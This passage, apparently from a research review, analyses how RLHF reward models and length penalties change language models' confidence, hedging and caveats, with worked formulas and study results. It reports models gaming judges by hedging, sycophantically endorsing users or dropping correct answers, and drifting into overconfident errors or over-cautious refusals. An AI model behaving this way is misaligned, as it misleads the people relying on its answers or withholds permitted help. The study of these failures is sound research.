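Leng and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models' stated confidence was spread across the scale from 0 to 10 before RLHF and clustered near the top afterwards.

They also report that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, but their Llama3-8B results are less clear. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

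Better accuracy explains the fall. If a model is overconfident at every level, then

calibration error = average stated confidence − accuracy

so adding accuracy to the error recovers the average confidence. In the mathematics example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which implies that average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. On the same assumption, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. The model became more accurate and slightly more confident, although it had been far too confident to begin with.

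Other results are mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes a 2023 finding that RLHF improved the calibration of models' stated confidence but made their internal probabilities less reliable. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with the ordinary reward, its stated confidence did not change. Training against a reward model that penalizes doubt doesn't always make the policy more confident. The policy has to write both hedged and plain versions of its answers often enough for training to reinforce one over the other, and other features of the answers may affect the score more.

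Leng and colleagues also found a way to make low confidence pay. Their method, PPO-C, scores the answer without its confidence number and then computes

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores one point above the running average of recent scores, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse, so admitting doubt by stating 20% confidence adds 0.6. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, training Llama3-8B with this adjustment cut its calibration error to 0.05, from 0.17 under ordinary training, and hardly changed its accuracy.

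The formula uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, so a convincing wrong answer still gets a higher score when it is stated confidently. It also applies only when the prompt asks for a number, and a manager asking about missed appointments wouldn't ask for one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the related philosophical argument that a model could report 70% confidence, be right 70% of the time, and still word every answer as "The answer is X".

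### A reward that charges for hedges openly

Some rewards penalise hedging by design. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and counts the errors. This gives the captioning model an incentive to hedge, because calling a red awning "blue" counts as an error, but calling it "possibly blue, or red" might not.

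The judge's instructions therefore treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear, but allow it when the image is ambiguous. On top of this, a program counts phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "might be", "about", "roughly" and "hard to tell". Each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words, and the reward then becomes

reward × exp(−0.1 × number of hedges beyond the free ones)

Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five leave about 61% of it. Unlike the judge, the program doesn't check whether the image is ambiguous.

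The trained model produced 1.75 listed hedging phrases per 100 words without the phrase penalty and 0.89 with it, below the 1.11 allowed without penalty. On 160 test images, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The model dropped about half its hedges with little change in either count, which suggests that many of them weren't protecting readers from mistakes. The comparison doesn't include the rate before reinforcement learning, though, so it can't show how much of the hedging came from gaming the judge.

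*ClaimDiff-RL* applies this penalty only to captions, where the judge can look at the image. The phrase list would work badly on the clinic proposals. All three versions are too short to be allowed a hedge without a penalty. Version A contains "about a fifth" and "may do nearly as well", so its reward would fall to 82%. Version C would lose just as much because it contains "about a fifth" and "Results may vary". The counter would miss A's condition about current phone numbers and its sentence about two small studies, because neither uses a listed phrase. It would also reward the policy for changing "about a fifth" to "a fifth", which makes the claim more precise than the evidence supports.

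### Would a specific caveat fare better?

The hedge that Fein and colleagues used could precede any answer, so by the standard in the first section it is close to boilerplate, and marking it down may be right. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" might still give a good score to a specific caveat, such as "That figure comes from two small studies, both in cities." Hu and colleagues' finding that a judge rewarded information suggests as much. Quiz questions also have one right answer, while a proposal can be good in one clinic and bad in another. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with checkable answers.

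The objection is strong for conditions, gaps in the evidence and rival options, but weaker for degrees of doubt. "There is a two-in-three chance that the saving will appear" conveys much the same kind of information as a medium confidence label, and the quiz results are direct evidence about statements of that kind. The objection also doesn't justify the preference for plain wrong answers over hedged ones, since even a generic warning would help someone reading a wrong answer.

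How reward models affect specific caveats depends on what they have learned to penalise. If they penalise only hedging phrases, a policy can avoid the penalty by replacing "I'm not sure this holds outside cities" with "Both studies took place in cities", which is arguably an improvement. If they penalise anything that weakens a recommendation, the rewritten caveat will lose points too. None of these studies distinguishes between the two possibilities.

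A fairer test would begin with real proposals and add clauses of equal length. For the sentence on missed appointments, three invented clauses of eleven words each would do:

| Added clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "and that figure covers first visits as well as follow-up visits" | A neutral detail |
| "though I am not entirely sure that this figure is right" | General doubt |
| "though that figure comes from two small studies, both in cities" | A specific gap in the evidence |

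The neutral version's score minus the original sentence's score gives the effect of the added words alone. Subtracting the neutral version's score from the scores of the other two versions gives the effects of the general doubt and the specific caveat. The test would need many proposals and several wordings. It would also need to vary the position of the doubt, because a doubt in the opening words may affect the score more than one near the end.

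A test would also need to vary whether the caveat matters. One prompt could describe a rural clinic and another a clinic in the same cities as the studies. A good reward model should reward the caveat more for the rural clinic. If the caveat changed the score by the same amount in both cases, the model would be scoring the wording without regard to the reader's situation. Researchers should report the size of each score difference as well as which version scored higher, because even a small difference can decide what the trained policy writes.

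## Where does the opposite pressure, toward short answers, come from?

Developers have two reasons to shorten what a model writes. Reward models often score longer answers too highly, so a policy can learn to write more than readers need. Every extra token also takes computing time and keeps the user waiting. Most remedies change the reward, either by penalizing length or by training the reward model so that length doesn't affect its scores.

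### A price per token

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

reward = score − alpha × number of tokens

*ODIN* (2024), a paper on keeping length out of reward models, used this formula with an alpha tuned by hand. A constant alpha is hard to set because the relation between score and length shifts as the policy's answers change. An alpha that cancels the length bonus early in training can be too high or too low later.

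Alpha also sets how much a caveat must raise the reward model's score to be worth including. The clause about two small studies in version A has eleven words, or about 13 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, which would subtract 0.52 or 1.04 points for the clause. The clause would have to raise the reward model's score by at least that much to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those increases correspond to predicting that 63% or 74% of labellers prefer the answer with the clause to the same answer without it.

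*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much milder penalty of 0.001 points per character. With that penalty, the clause needs only a 52% preference. The comparison is rough because reward models don't share a scale, but it shows how much the threshold depends on a number that a developer picks by trial and error.

A per-token penalty lowers the scores of A and C equally relative to B, so if the reward model already scored C's filler above A's caveats, it still does. The same is true of any correction based only on length.

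### Teaching the reward model to disregard length

Developers can instead change the comparisons that the reward model learns from. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. They report that reward models trained on these pairs show less length bias, and that policies trained with those reward models give more concise answers.

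A and C would make a useful pair because they are equal in length. A labeller who picks A teaches the reward model to score the caveats above the filler. Pairs of unequal length are riskier because someone has to decide what counts as similar content. The advice to the manager in both A and B is to send text messages, so someone could label them as one answer at two lengths. The reward model would then learn to treat the condition and the rival option as padding.

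The method in *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score and a length score. Their sum has to predict the labellers' choices, as in ordinary training. Training also minimises an extra term:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's toward one. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone. The paper reports that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given answer length, its policies also did better than those trained with a per-token length penalty.

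Labellers may have preferred longer answers partly because those answers stated conditions and admitted gaps in the evidence. That part of their preference also correlates with length, so training removes some of it from the quality score. The quality score can still reward a caveat identifiable from its wording, but other long answers must then score lower to keep the overall correlation between quality score and length near zero.

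### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and edit its scores. They assume that

score = quality + bonus for length

and estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers of different lengths. Subtracting the curve leaves an estimate of quality. Correcting about 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the method raised results on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for the mild penalty per character.

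The method makes the strong assumption that proposals of any two lengths have the same average true quality. If longer proposals are better on average because they state their conditions, the curve includes that advantage and the correction removes it. A caveat then improves the corrected score only if it raises the original score by more than the same number of typical words would.

Leaderboards make a similar adjustment. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each system's answers with reference answers, and *ODIN* notes that some open models had risen in its rankings by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The length-controlled version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates how often a system would win if both answers were equally long. Leaderboards affect training indirectly, because developers use them to choose between training methods, as Huang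 and colleagues did. Length control mostly removes the advantage of long answers and isn't meant to reward short ones, although Lamparth and colleagues caution that the adjusted win rate still shifts with answer length.

### Reward models that overshoot

Some reward models now give long answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics, because a correct solution can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

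DeBERTa, the 2023 model, usually chose the correct solution when it was long but performed at chance when it was short. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, and could prefer a short wrong one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias toward short answers.

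A reward model can reasonably score the 477-word solution lower, since 171 words were enough, but it shouldn't rank that solution below a wrong answer. The extra words were padding, so the test can't show how these models treat a long answer whose extra words are caveats. The bias against length also doesn't extend to every kind of prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues measured the same four newer models on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, three still slightly favoured longer answers.

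Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models scored them with and without the correction. With all the AlpacaEval answers pooled together, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure, the length bias had nearly vanished. The correlation among answers to the same prompt looks very different:

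| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The average absolute value rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K's maths problems. The sign changed in five of the ten cases. After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K.

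Only the correlation within a prompt affects selection, because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends only on score differences within a prompt, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

An invented example shows how length can correlate with score across questions but not within them. Suppose a factual question gets answers of 20 and 60 words, both scoring 1, and a planning question gets answers of 200 and 240 words, both scoring 3. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by about 0.42 for every 40 words. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation, but it also puts the 240-word plan 0.42 points below the 200-word plan, although the reward model had scored them equally. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would then favour the shorter plan by nearly 70 to 1, so if the extra 40 words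 were the plan's conditions, the policy would usually omit them.

The practical damage in the re-test was small. Answers chosen by the corrected scores won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval against answers chosen by the uncorrected scores. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correction used one untuned setting for all five reward models, and tuning it might give better results.

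Fein and colleagues' own correction uses long and short answers to the same prompt to estimate the direction that represents length in the reward model's internal state, then removes it. This cut the average correlation within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The two papers share authors, who were therefore comparing a rival method with their own. Estimating the bias from answers to the same prompt is still sounder, for the reason given in the example.

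### Paying only for necessary sentences

Checklist rewards let answers grow because extra sentences cost nothing. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, introduced a reward called FORK in October 2026 that charges for them. It combines coverage, which is the usual checklist reward, with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct:

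reward = (1 + b²) × precision × coverage / (b² × precision + coverage)

With b at 1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. A larger b gives coverage more weight.

A grader model decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Each criterion the answer meets carries one credit, divided equally among the sentences that helped meet it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. Because the threshold is always above zero, a sentence that serves no criterion always counts as unnecessary, however useful it is to the reader.

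Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Answers averaged 9,195 characters with the ordinary coverage reward and 3,533 with FORK, while checklist coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. A stronger model then compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the checklists. It chose FORK's answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the best competing coverage method, which adds criteria during training, and 3.1% for the ordinary coverage reward.

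The judge's safety rating also rose, from 5.46 out of 7 for the untrained model to 6.06 with FORK, while the ordinary reward lowered it to 4.98. This is good evidence that an answer can lose most of its length without becoming less safe. But medical checklists often include criteria for warnings, so many of the caveats in those answers met a criterion, and cutting them would have lowered the score.

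The clinic proposals show what happens to the others. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to recommending a specific measure and stating the size of the expected effect, and the grader accepts every sentence as correct. The second column of results adds a third criterion, stating when the measure would fail.

| | Two criteria | Three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A, with useful caveats | 0.67 | 0.86 |
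| B, with none | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| C, with filler | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With two criteria, all three versions have full coverage, but only two of A's four sentences earn credit. A's sentences about current mobile numbers and phoning fewer patients count as waste, as do C's remarks on quick, readable messages. B gets a perfect score. Once someone thinks to add a criterion about when the measure would fail, the sentence about mobile numbers earns credit and A scores higher than B.

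A's clause about two small studies doesn't lower its reward in either case, because it shares a sentence with the effect size. FORK counts sentences, so a policy can keep a caveat by attaching it to a sentence that already gets credit. The check for factual correctness may even favor the caveat, because the grader is instructed to mark a claim as uncertain if it presents a narrow finding as general, as B does with the result from two urban studies. If B lost the credit for that sentence, its reward in the first column would fall to 0.67, the same as A's. A grader without information about the studies would have less reason to mark B's claim as uncertain.

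Much therefore depends on which criteria reach the checklist. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and refines checklists automatically, includes a step that looks for criteria a weak, evasive answer could pass. Its instructions to the assessor give "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as an example of a criterion that rewards hedging, and suggest checking instead whether the answer states the assumed value and applies it consistently. The aim is sensible, since an answer that only lists unknowns is useless. But the replacement would give full credit to a plan that uses an assumed figure throughout without calling it an assumption. Under a reward like FORK, adding a sentence to label the assumption could lower the score.

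### Penalties on long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. The pressure to shorten this text comes from the cost of generating it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys methods for shortening it and names accuracy and the number of tokens as the two primary measures of success. Most of the tests use mathematics and code, so a method could do well on both measures while removing every caveat from a business plan.

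Whether a penalty on reasoning length affects the proposal depends on which tokens it counts. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes the common version as counting the whole output, including the final answer. A token in a caveat is then penalized as much as a token of redundant reasoning. The policy can shorten either one, and it loses the least reward by cutting whatever contributes least to the score.

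Other penalties apply only to the length of the reasoning. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes one that starts at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cancels the whole reward at 16,000. Under this penalty, accuracy on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied context, fell from 24.6% to 20.91%. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely hurt results on hard competition mathematics. Such penalties could still remove caveats from the final answer, because a model that stops reasoning early may never identify that the plan depends on current phone numbers. The losses in accuracy make this plausible, though they don't measure it.

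Some developers apply the length penalty only to correct answers, which can make training more stable, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). A proposal has no answer key, so developers would need another way to decide which proposals to penalize for length.

### What developers train and what they ask for

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how responses grew quickly during training, mostly in the reasoning, although the reward model judged only the final answer. To shorten them, NVIDIA added an adjustment that favours responses shorter than others to the same prompt. It also gave a bonus to the shortest responses among those with top quality scores, with separate amounts for the reasoning and the answer. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses both methods.

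Comparing lengths within a prompt avoids the error in the pooled correction, and NVIDIA similarly says it doesn't want to penalise inherently complex problems. The quality condition protects a caveat only if the reward model values it. Suppose response A includes caveats and response B is shorter because it omits them. If both reach the top tier, B gets the bonus for being shorter. If the caveats lift A into the top tier and B falls short, B can't get the bonus.

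*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), on a small NVIDIA conversational model, reports that final answers grew longer along with the reasoning. The developers raised the length penalties on both, and found that alternately tightening and loosening the penalties improved accuracy while limiting verbosity. They also trained on two samples without reasoning for every one with it. A length penalty on a sample without reasoning can shorten only the final answer.

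Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent had nearly the opposite problem in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*. On open-ended questions, their policy wrote longer and longer answers with little reasoning behind them. To make longer answers come with more reasoning, they penalised answers that exceeded the reasoning by more than 512 tokens. A further penalty applies to answers over 1,024 tokens, starting at about half a point on a quality scale from −5 to 5 and reaching two points at about 4,000 tokens. All three clinic proposals are far below both limits, so their caveats would not be penalised, whereas a per-token penalty applies from the first word.

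Developers can also ask for short answers in a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) or through a verbosity setting like the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so whoever controls the prompt can remove it and compare the answers with and without it. A trained preference for brevity is part of the model, so a manager who asks for every condition and risk can try to counteract it but can't remove it.

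Training can also turn an instruction into a habit. Zeng and colleagues trained their model with a system prompt that tells it to end with a summary of its thinking and a clear conclusion. The reward then reinforces whatever kind of summary scores well. The model could raise a doubt about the phone records in its reasoning but leave it out of the summary, so the doubt would not reach the manager.

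## What happens to expressed doubt when training shortens answers?

Under a length penalty, a caveat increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty for its tokens. The odds formula gives how often the model keeps a caveat above or below that threshold.

### When a caveat survives

Take two drafts of a proposal that are identical except that one contains a caveat. Let the caveat have k tokens and raise the reward model's score by s, including any bonus for the extra length. With a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, the caveat changes the total reward by

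s − λ × k / 100

and the odds formula from the first section gives the odds that the trained policy includes it:

odds after training = odds before × exp((s − λ × k / 100) / beta)

Training makes the caveat more common if s is larger than λ × k / 100, and rarer if s is smaller.

The change can be abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that the caveat has 40 tokens and raises the score by 0.5, the starting model includes it half the time, and beta is 0.1.

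| Penalty per 100 tokens | Cost of the caveat | Net effect on reward | Share of proposals with the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 73% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 4.7% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.5 means that 62% of labellers would prefer the proposal with the caveat. At a penalty of 2, the policy still omits the caveat from 95% of proposals. The reward model in this example accurately reflects the labellers' preferences, but the penalty outweighs the gain.

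The developer would get little warning from average length that proposals were losing caveats. Removing a 40-token caveat from a 500-token proposal shortens it by 8%, and so does removing 40 tokens of filler.

At a beta of 1, the penalty of 2 lowers the caveat's share only from 62% to 43%. Under best-of-n with four draws and even starting odds, the penalty reduces how often the reader sees the caveat from 15 times in 16 to once in 16.

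The policy can keep a caveat if the wording is shorter. At a penalty of 2, a 20-token version that adds the same 0.5 to the reward loses only 0.4 to the length penalty, and the policy would include it 73% of the time. This requires the starting model to write the short version occasionally and the reward model to score it as highly as the long one. If the reward model already lowers the score for a hedge, s is negative and the length penalty reduces the reward further.

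### Shorter answers that are wrong more often

Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects a model's stated confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using GRPO and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, which had almost always given hedged quiz answers lower scores. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions. They set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each.

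They then gave each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference answers. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
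|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

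Training without a penalty barely changed the model's confidence, accuracy or calibration. With the largest penalty, its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15 points, while its stated confidence rose by 4 points. A well-calibrated model's confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy.

The penalty made the model more overconfident, mainly by making its answers less accurate rather than by changing its tone. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the increase. (The reported calibration error at penalty 8 is slightly below 0.43, perhaps because the two figures don't cover exactly the same answers.)

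Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers to check. Lamparth and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The score fell from 0.72 without the penalty to 0.65 at penalty 8. A developer could correct the calibration error by scaling down every stated probability, but that wouldn't improve this score because the answers would stay in the same order.

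At penalty 4, the changes were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Answers were about as long as before training, so the penalty had roughly cancelled the growth that the reward model caused. The clear harm appeared at penalty 8, where answers were 11% shorter than the original model's. Mild penalties may be fairly safe, or four seeds may have been too few to detect a smaller effect. Results also varied considerably between seeds at penalty 8, where the interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

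The comparison with penalty 0 is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, but how it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues reason that the reward model scores confident wording higher and that a length penalty removes hedges, but they didn't check whether confident answers earned more reward during these runs. They consider refusals an unlikely explanation, partly because the grader compared each answer with a reference. However, they didn't count refusals, and a refusal would also fail that comparison and lower accuracy. A strong penalty could also have moved the policy further from its starting point and damaged it more generally. A run with an equally strong penalty on some harmless feature would help separate these explanations.

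### From trivia to proposals

The penalty can't have changed the stated probabilities directly, because "84%" takes no more tokens than "44%" and the training prompts were general instructions, not quizzes that asked for a number. The rise in confidence must have been a side effect of changes in how the model wrote ordinary answers.

A caveat in a proposal is more likely to be cut, because every word of it lowers the reward, so we might expect a larger effect on caveats than the 4-point rise in stated confidence. But the reward model may score a specific caveat, such as the sentence about current mobile numbers, far higher than general doubt. The experiment can't settle this because nobody counted the hedges, conditions or alternatives in the shortened answers. The 34 tokens that disappeared between penalty 0 and penalty 8 could have been caveats, filler or useful advice.

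The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which is short for a business plan. A larger model might learn to shorten its answers without losing accuracy.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues interpret their result as bias substitution, meaning that when a developer removes one bias from the reward, the policy shifts towards another feature that the reward model favours. They illustrate this with a simple model that can be solved by hand, in which all variables are normally distributed.

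Describe each answer by its length, its confidence and its quality, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Let the reward be

reward = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

where only quality matters to the reader. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and σ (sigma) the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With bell curves, the optimal policy keeps the same spread of answers but moves the averages. Each feature's average moves by its covariance with the reward, divided by beta, so for confidence:

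average confidence = (b + ρ × a) / beta

Removing the length bias sets a to zero and leaves b / beta, so average confidence changes by −ρ × a / beta. If longer answers tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and confidence rises.

Suppose that a is 0.1, b is 0.05, beta is 0.1 and ρ is −0.4. All of these are invented.

| | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 |
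| Trained with the length bias | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Trained after its removal | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, equally for both trained policies. This preference hardly shows when there is a length bonus, because the bonus rewards long answers, which are less confident. When the bonus is removed, the preference becomes visible, and answers end up slightly shorter than the starting model's. They get shorter even though the corrected reward no longer depends on length, because confident answers tend to be short.

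The value of b determines how confident the policy ends up, but it doesn't affect how much the correction changes that confidence. The change depends only on the strength of the length bias and how length and confidence go together in the starting model. Subtracting p × length changes average confidence by −ρ × p / beta, so a penalty that more than cancels the length bias causes a larger change.

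Average quality changes by −σ × a / beta, so removing the length bias also lowers quality if the starting model's longer answers were better.

The example is simplified, since real answers aren't normally distributed and real reward models aren't linear. But it does identify a useful measurement to take before training, the correlation between length and doubt in the model's answers. Longer answers may contain more doubt, because hedges take words and models tend to write more when they are unsure.

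A length penalty could also favour telling people that they are right. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The original model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

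An independent audit of Skywork-Llama-8B compared answers with rewritten versions of the same length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a strong language model judged undesirable, including an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting detail. If a length penalty leads a policy to drop the caveat that the evidence comes from two small studies, the policy could in principle use the same tokens for invented evidence. The audit examined only scores and didn't test whether trained policies learn to do this.

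It is debatable whether the trivia result counts as bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as unrelated to true quality, but before training it was a fair guide to which answers were right. By their definitions, the damage might therefore count as overcorrection, where the developer removes something useful along with the bias, though the measured harm is the same in either case.

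### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a stored set of answers, checking whether it still ranks the better answers first and whether its scores still rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every stored answer.

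The proof uses the bell-curve model with one fixed reward, one fixed correction and one fixed set of test answers. It applies to four starting models that differ only in how their features correlate. In this version, a, b, w and beta are all 1, and length and confidence are negatively correlated to match the case of hedging.

| Length and confidence (ρ) | Length and quality (σ) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
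|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The stored answers and their scores are the same in all four rows, and so is every statistic computed from them. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and answers collected from other sources don't show how length and confidence are related in those models. Adding more or harder stored answers doesn't help.

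Tests that only check rankings also can't detect changes in how widely the scores are spread. Correcting for length usually changes this spread, which affects training the way a change in beta would.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Stored answers can still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models of varying accuracy, in which accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with performance under reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help in choosing between reward models, but too weak to rule out a side effect on caveats.

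The proof also depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who samples answers from the starting model and knows beta can use the odds formula to reweight them and estimate how often the trained policy will hedge. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

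A more reliable check is to train two policies, one with the correction and one without, and compare what they write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify the outcome, although this is nearly true by definition because they define the outcomes by those differences. The comparison covers only the features someone chose to measure. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but a policy could pass on all three and still have stopped mentioning rival options.

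Training can also make hedges misleading without changing their average number, by removing some from wrong answers and adding the same number to right ones.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models or in direct training on preferences. None came with the evidence needed to rule out bias substitution.

Five methods lowered answer quality in at least one setting. For two of them, the evidence comes from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve improved a measure of answer quality after training or selection, but their developers didn't track enough other features to show what else had changed. Nobody had isolated how the remaining thirteen affect the quality of what the policy writes.

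The length correction by Zhao and colleagues is one of the twelve. They train the reward model to remove the curve they had fitted to its scores, and they say this separates length from reward while preserving what the model learned about preferences. In all seven settings they reported, answers became shorter and won more length-controlled comparisons. A policy that had also stopped expressing doubt could produce the same results. Nobody measured the confidence of the resulting policies, for this method or for any of the other 29.

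The lack of evidence that length corrections are safe doesn't show that they cause harm, and the standard of evidence is demanding. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families, which they didn't do in their own training experiment. The survey mainly shows that developers haven't checked whether length corrections remove caveats, and the answer for a published correction isn't in the paper that introduced it.

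### Excess caution under a similar penalty

Shortening doesn't always make a model sound bolder. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B trained with and without a length penalty. As training went on, GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the starting models. Win rates dropped markedly late in training without the penalty. Training was steadier with the penalty, but win rates still declined towards the end.

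Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to exploits that length doesn't capture, such as "excessive caution". Lamparth and colleagues describe the examples as over-cautious refusals.

The bell-curve model can explain this result. Refusals are usually short, so refusing correlates negatively with length, as confidence may. Miao and colleagues' reward models for dialogue learned from comparisons that covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, where a refusal is sometimes the better answer. Under a length penalty, refusing could then both earn a higher score from the reward model and reduce the penalty. Skywork-Llama-8B may reward different behaviour, which would explain why the same kind of penalty led to confident errors in one experiment and refusals in the other.

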